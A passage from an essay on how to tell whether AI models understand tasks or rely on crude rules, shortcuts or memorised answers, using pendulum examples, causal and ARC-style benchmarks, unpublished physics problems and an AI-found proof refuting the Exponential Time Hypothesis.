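This view could excuse any failure, since a defender can always say that the model contains a sound mechanism that wasn't used. The claim is worth taking seriously only when someone finds the mechanism.

In 2024, Vafa and colleagues trained a network on the turns of Manhattan taxi rides. It nearly always predicted legal turns, but its routes sometimes implied impossible streets, and it performed much worse when forced to take detours. The researchers concluded that the network was very far from having recovered the street map. Beckmann, Queloz and a colleague later recovered an accurate map from inside the same network. They traced its errors to a weak signal for the taxi's position, which noise could overwhelm on long or unusual routes.

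The orbit network seems different. Liu and colleagues found a poor map of space inside it, and nobody has found a force law there that some other mechanism overrides.

Gupta and Pruthi would want more than an accurate map or a working circuit as evidence of understanding in any of these cases. They point out that someone can check every step of Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes without seeing why the steps come in that order. Similarly, a network may add angles correctly without grasping why its method works. The working definition of understanding doesn't require that grasp.

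How to improve a model depends on whether it lacks a reliable mechanism or has one that unreliable mechanisms outweigh. Daking Rai and colleagues studied language models that failed to balance brackets because their reliable mechanisms were outweighed. Strengthening those mechanisms raised accuracy from about zero to nearly 100%. That can't work for a network like the one trained on orbits, which would first have to learn the mechanism it lacks.

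## Tests that tell lucky rules, shortcuts and stored answers apart

Looking inside a network takes a lot of work, and outsiders can't do it for most commercial models. It is usually easier to change the test and see whether the predictor still succeeds, as Pfungst did with Clever Hans. A single change rarely shows how the predictor succeeds, because most results fit more than one explanation.

### Six tests

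The table gives the result to expect from each test if one explanation accounts for all of a predictor's success.

| Test | Crude rule in a simple region | Shortcut | Lookup table | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare with a trivial baseline | a good baseline comes close | beats it | beats it | beats it, unless the region is simple |
| Widen the range of cases | errors grow with distance from the old range | fails where the correlation stops | no answer, or an old one | still right |
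| Remove or reverse a suspected cue | no effect | guesses, or gives the answer the cue indicates | no effect, unless the cue helps find the entry | no effect |
| Use fresh items of the same kind | still right | still right | fails | still right |
| Make a change that should not matter | no effect | fails if the change affects the cue | fails if the entry no longer matches | no effect |
| Inspect the mechanism | a rule that omits something important elsewhere | an answer that depends on the cue | stored cases and no method | a model of what produces the answers |

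Comparing a predictor with a baseline reveals more about the test region than about the predictor. If predicting "no change" scores almost as well as an elaborate model, the region is simple for that purpose, and no predictor could have shown much skill there. Skill scores measure how much a predictor improves on the baseline.

Reversing a cue is more informative than removing it. A predictor may do badly without a cue just because the altered cases look strange. But if it gives the specific wrong answer that the reversed cue indicates, strangeness is a poor explanation. Hans did this when Pfungst stayed bent over too long.

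Freeborn observes that arguments about whether networks memorise or generalise often stand in for arguments about whether they understand. Testing a network on new items can show whether it memorises or generalises, but not whether it understands, because a network that relies on shortcuts can also pass.

None of these tests separates a lucky rule from a crude rule that somebody chose for good reason. The engineer and the novice would get identical test results because they differed only in how they chose the formula.

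### Testing the pendulum predictors

Predictor A uses the narrow-swing formula, B goes by the metal of the bob, C looks up a stored answer by catalogue number, and D solves the full equation of motion. Suppose the bobs are all the same size and each pendulum has its catalogue number stamped on the rod. Every swing starts at 10 degrees, except in the 90-degree test.

| Test | A: formula | B: bob-reader | C: catalogue | D: full equation |
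|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare with always answering 1.5 s | far better | far better | far better | far better |
| Release at 90° | 15% too low | 16% too low | 15% too low | right |
| Swap the brass and steel bobs | right | wrong by a factor of two | right | right |
| Add a 1 m brass pendulum with no number | right | right | no answer | right |
| Add a 0.5 m brass pendulum with no number | right | 41% too high | no answer | right |
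| Shuffle the catalogue numbers | right | right | sometimes wrong by a factor of two | right |
| Inspect the method | leaves out the angle | leaves out the length | a list of timings | includes length and angle |

At 90 degrees the 1 m pendulum takes 2.37 seconds, while A, B and C all still predict about 2. Someone who ran only this test might conclude that all three predictors had the same fault. Swapping the bobs identifies B, which predicts 1 second for the long pendulum and 2 seconds for the short one. Testing the pendulum without a number identifies C. Only A fails at 90 degrees and passes the other tests.

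Identifying the explanation therefore takes a pattern of failures, because no single failure is enough. For example, B and C both fail on the new 0.5 m pendulum, so that failure alone doesn't show which of them you are testing. The pattern also depends on changing one thing at a time. If the catalogue numbers were stamped on the bobs, swapping the bobs would move the numbers too, and C would make the same errors as B.

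The baseline of 1.5 seconds is too crude to be very informative here. A's formula is a better baseline, and D beats it by only 0.2% on narrow swings. Unlike the other tests, this comparison shows that the workshop is a simple region.

### What the tests can miss

Testers can only remove a cue that they suspect. If a workshop keeps its long brass pendulums on the top shelf, a predictor could go by the shelf alone. A tester who suspected that it was using the metal would swap the bobs, return the pendulums to their shelves and find no errors, because the shelf would still match the length.

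Whether a change "should not matter" depends on what the prediction is for. Swapping a pendulum's brass bob for a steel one makes no difference to someone timing it with a stopwatch. But steel is slightly less dense than brass, so the air supports a slightly larger share of a steel bob's weight, which would slow a clock by roughly half a second a day. An observatory that timed stars by its clock would want a predictor that accounted for the metal.

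A predictor that works over a wider region can also fail outside it. D passes every test in the table, but its equation assumes a rigid rod, so it fails for a bob released from above the horizontal on a string. The string goes slack and the bob falls straight down. D also takes g to be 9.81 m/s², so on the Moon it would predict about 2 seconds for a swing that takes 5. Changing one number would correct D for the Moon, while B has no fix that simple, but a test on Earth can't reveal either predictor's error there.

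### A causal benchmark that passed its early checks

A benchmark called CLadder now combines most of these tests. Its questions describe a network of causes, give some probabilities and ask something like whether doing Y would make X more likely. A program released in 2023 generates the questions from templates, so researchers can always produce new ones, which makes the benchmark hard to pass by storing answers.

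Early checks found little evidence of shortcuts in CLadder. Its designers replaced the nouns with nonsense words, which made essentially no difference to the models' scores. Another group searched many benchmarks for surface features that predict the answers and ranked CLadder among the least vulnerable.

Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) then found cues that these checks had missed, in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*. Many questions about the effect of an action can be answered by comparing the first two probabilities in the text, even when the question gives seven. A random forest trained on superficial features of the text got 87% of the yes-or-no answers right. This is a much stronger baseline than guessing, which would get 50%, and is close to the accuracy of current language models.

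Clarke and colleagues also deleted the opening description and the account of what causes what, without which formal causal reasoning can't reach an answer. The accuracy of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. When they deleted some or all of the probabilities as well, the models still did 11 to 21 points better than chance. But deleting a seemingly unimportant word could make a large difference. On one question, GPT-5.2 went from always right to almost always wrong when they deleted "hard" from "hard-working".

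Clarke and colleagues think the models probably learned the generator's patterns from CLadder questions in their training data. Four models that had probably not been trained on any CLadder questions scored between 52% and 64%, and all four scored above 80% after training on 2,000 examples. So training on such questions would be enough to explain the high scores, though nobody outside the companies can check whether it happened.

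There are two reasons to doubt this explanation. A person who saw two probabilities and no web of causes would reasonably guess by comparing them, so a model could do the same without having learned any quirk of the generator. On CounterBench, a similar benchmark from a different group, the leading models scored 49 to 52%, while the random forest trained on CLadder scored 79%. If the models had learned the same patterns as the forest, they should have scored about as well. Something about CounterBench may have lowered the models' scores, or they may rely on patterns that nobody has identified. The deletions are better evidence, because they show that a model can score high on CLadder without using the web of causes.

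### ConceptARC: comparing answers with stated rules

Another way to learn how a predictor works is to ask it. In 2019 François Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of coloured-grid puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few grids before and after a change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. ConceptARC is a simpler set of 480 such puzzles, built around 16 concepts such as "inside and outside".

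In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked three models for both the new grid and the rule behind it. The models were o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, all since superseded. Each received the problems once as images and once as text, with the digits 0 to 9 standing for the colours. The researchers judged by hand whether each stated rule was the intended one, another rule that fitted the examples, or a rule that didn't fit them.

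In one problem, the intended answer is the colour in the middle. Claude instead listed the digits that appeared least often, picked the second smallest and got the right answer. The digits are arbitrary labels for colours, so this rule would stop working if someone numbered the colours differently. In another problem, the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini instead sorted the shapes by size and then by colour number, and removed the first two. This fitted every example but gave the wrong grid on the test.

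For the main comparison, the models could also write and run Python programs. Combining the figures for right and wrong grids gives the share of all problems for which each model stated the intended rule:

| Model | Text: right grid | Text: intended rule | Images: right grid | Images: intended rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 57.3% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 46.0% | 5.8% | 23.5% |
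| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 57.5% | 6.9% | 14.4% |

When the problems were given as text, accuracy overstated how often o3 and Gemini had found the intended abstraction. For about 27% of their correct grids, they stated a different rule. People got 73% of the grids right and stated a different rule for about 7% of those. When the problems were given as images, accuracy understated how often all three models had found the abstraction, because they often stated the intended rule but drew the wrong grid, sometimes after misjudging its size. Without Python, o3 solved only 5.6% of the image problems, so much of its difficulty was probably in reading the images and drawing the grids.

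Claude's results complicate the conclusion about text. Claude stated the intended rule slightly more often than it got the grid right, and as often as o3 did, so o3's 20-point lead in accuracy disappears if you score the rules instead. Ranking by accuracy would therefore be a poor way to tell which of these models grasped the concepts most often.

A model's stated rule doesn't prove how the model found its answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku described carrying the one when it had added 36 and 59 in a different way. Beger and colleagues found that the rules matched the grids in over 90% of the cases they examined, which shows that the rules could have produced those grids. When the researchers ran some problems three times, a model's rule fell into the same category every time for only about 55% of them. The comparison with people is also limited, because people saw only images, nearly a fifth of their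 rules for correct grids couldn't be classified, and nobody had collected rules for their wrong grids.

The researchers therefore also tried a change that should not matter, replacing the ten digits in the original ARC puzzles with punctuation marks. The accuracy of a newer model, GPT-5.2, fell from 77% to 63% in one run and from 81% to 67% in another. They conclude that the model had adapted too closely to the digits. This seems likely, though grids of punctuation marks may also be harder for a language model to read.

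### More uses of the same rule

A model that has grasped a rule should be able to use it in more than one way. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) tested this in *PotARCin* with the public ARC puzzles and five newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For each puzzle, the model had to write the rule as a program, tell valid examples from faulty ones, invent an example, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from a finished grid to a possible starting grid. The models solved 63 to 89% of the ordinary puzzles but managed all five uses for only 21 to 58%.

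Part of that drop is arithmetic, since a model with an independent 90% chance of passing each use would pass all five only 59% of the time. To allow for this, the researchers took 20 rules that GPT-5.4 had first used without error. The model failed at least once in 25.5% of trials when given five different uses of a rule, and in 20.2% when given the same use five times. Varying the use finds more failures, but repeating a single use would have found most of them.

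In the same study, when a model had written a correct program but got another use of the rule wrong, the program and the answer agreed only 21% of the time. This low figure is unsurprising, because a correct program can hardly agree with a wrong answer. But these cases show that a model can state a rule correctly and then fail to follow it.

On 50 new puzzles that the researchers made by hand, the models managed all five uses for only 1 to 8%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 19% at spotting faulty examples, and MiniMax M2.5 scored 14%. Calling every example faulty would have scored 16%, so these scores are no evidence that either model could tell which examples were faulty.

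*ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that generates new problems for each of ConceptARC's 16 concepts. Eight models with public parameters averaged 54% on the old problems and 31% on the new ones. Memorisation could explain the drop, but the new problems may also be harder. In the old counting problems, for instance, the answer is usually a separate bar, while in the new ones the solver draws coloured stripes over the original grid. The models ranked in a similar order on both sets. A drop on new problems is good evidence of stored answers only if they are as difficult as the old ones, and nobody has shown that here.

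Each new problem comes with ten test grids. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one grid for 93% of the problems but all ten for only 23%. A solver who knew the rule but got one grid in twenty wrong would get all ten right about 60% of the time, so occasional mistakes alone probably don't explain the result.

Mondorf and colleagues also found that problems calling for the same operation, such as recolouring or moving objects, tended to have similar representations inside the model. In the layer where this was clearest, a problem was closer to one with the same operation than to one with a different operation in 73% of comparisons, against 50% by chance. The figure was still 72% when they compared only problems that looked alike. They haven't shown that the model uses this grouping to solve anything, and it may go unused, as Llama's circle of months does.

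### Unpublished physics problems

Success on a new problem can be more informative than failure, provided that the answer is unpublished and hard to guess. A model that fails may lack the method or may just have made a mistake. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 such problems, collected from specialists in theoretical physics. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. The problems have no answer choices, and the answers are precise numbers or sequences of numbers, so a model that guessed would score close to zero.

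OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 right when it could search the web and run its own programs, and 46 without the web. In February 2025, the models tested in *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* (2025) had left most research-level problems unsolved.

Many of the problems change something in a published calculation so that the old answer no longer applies. One changes a calculation about black holes from five-dimensional to four-dimensional spacetime. Two weaker models with web access, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged, while Astra adapted the equations. The weaker models' error is the kind to expect from a predictor that retrieves the nearest stored case.

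Some of the specialists had used AI tools while solving their own problems, so their answers could have leaked. But the researchers first marked several of Astra's answers as wrong, and then the specialists checked and found subtle errors in their own solutions. A model that had stored the specialists' answers would have repeated those errors.

Memory still played a large part. Several problems depend on detailed formulas that a person would have to look up, and Astra did nearly as well without the web, so it must have memorized much of the literature. It had stored the formulas needed to work out the answers rather than the answers themselves, much as Levesque's Book C stores the sums of pairs rather than of whole lists.

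Shortcuts are also implausible here. A surface cue can favour one of five options, or "yes" over "no", but it can't supply several correct digits. To get those digits, a model has to carry out the right calculation or an equivalent one. That rules out the explanations in the table for these calculations, though someone could still call the calculations a simple region for a system that knows the standard techniques. Chandra and colleagues partly agree with that description, calling the problems "turn-the-crank" research that extends known results.

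Astra failed only one problem, which gives a curve and asks for an equation that would produce it. None of the five models solved it. A physicist also has to build theories, decide which questions are worth asking and turn them into calculations. In Chandra and colleagues' experience, current models are poor at choosing interesting questions and at switching to a related problem when the first is too hard. They didn't measure this, and the 50 problems don't test such skills.

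### A proof that nobody had

Open problems in mathematics are a still stricter test, because there is no answer for anyone to leak. In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which computer scientists had relied on since 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three variables. Trying every choice takes about 2ⁿ steps. The hypothesis said that for some constant ε above zero, no method can do it in

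2^(εn)

steps. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the running time of the new algorithms as

2^(O(n log log n / √(log n))).

The O allows for a constant factor. Dividing the exponent by n leaves log log n / √(log n), which shrinks towards zero as n grows. The ratio eventually drops below any positive ε, so the hypothesis is false.

Neither system could have found this result in its training data. Hundreds of published results assumed the hypothesis was true, so, as in a test with the cue reversed, a model that followed the literature would have reached the wrong answer.

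OpenAI's proof, which Fortnow and Gasarch's blog *Computational Complexity* (2026) covered the week it was announced, came with a version in Lean. Lean is a language in which a computer checks that every step follows from earlier ones. A proof that merely resembles a good one fails this check, so the surface features that help on a multiple-choice exam are useless. Scientific American, reporting on an earlier OpenAI proof about the equations of fluid flow, wrote that such a check all but guarantees correctness. People still have to confirm that the statement in Lean is the one they meant to prove.

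A checker also removes the usual problem with picking the best of many attempts, which is how the newspaper found its perfect caller of coin tosses. If a system writes a million proofs and one passes, that proof is as sound as if it had been the only attempt.

We can't judge from the proof how original the system's ideas were. When an OpenAI model settled another conjecture earlier in 2026, Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* reported that the model had used known tools that appear to have been new to the area. The mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood thought people had probably made little progress because they believed the conjecture was true. But applying a known tool where nobody had thought to use it, as most human mathematics does, is more than retrieving an answer.

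The refutation also shows how misleading a test region can be. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that no algorithm of this type gives any speedup on general 3-SAT problems with fewer than about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables, a number with more than 1,800 digits. Timing these algorithms on every problem anyone could write down would not have revealed that the hypothesis was false, but a proof could because it covers every size.

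### From calculations to other domains

A model's success in physics and mathematics is strong evidence about its calculations and proofs, but weak evidence about tasks where using a cue can earn the same score as doing the task. GPT-5.6 Sol passed a Polish medical exam with the images removed, but a shortcut that earns marks on such an exam would not produce a proof that passes Lean's checks. Nobody has a similar checker for X-ray readings, and a wrong reading can look as convincing as a right one.

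Even within physics, the 50 problems cover some fields more than others. Chandra and colleagues found it easier to collect hard problems with checkable answers in quantum field theory than in areas less suited to exact calculation. Developers can also train a model more easily where answers are easy to check, by rewarding correct ones, so the model may perform better in those fields than elsewhere.
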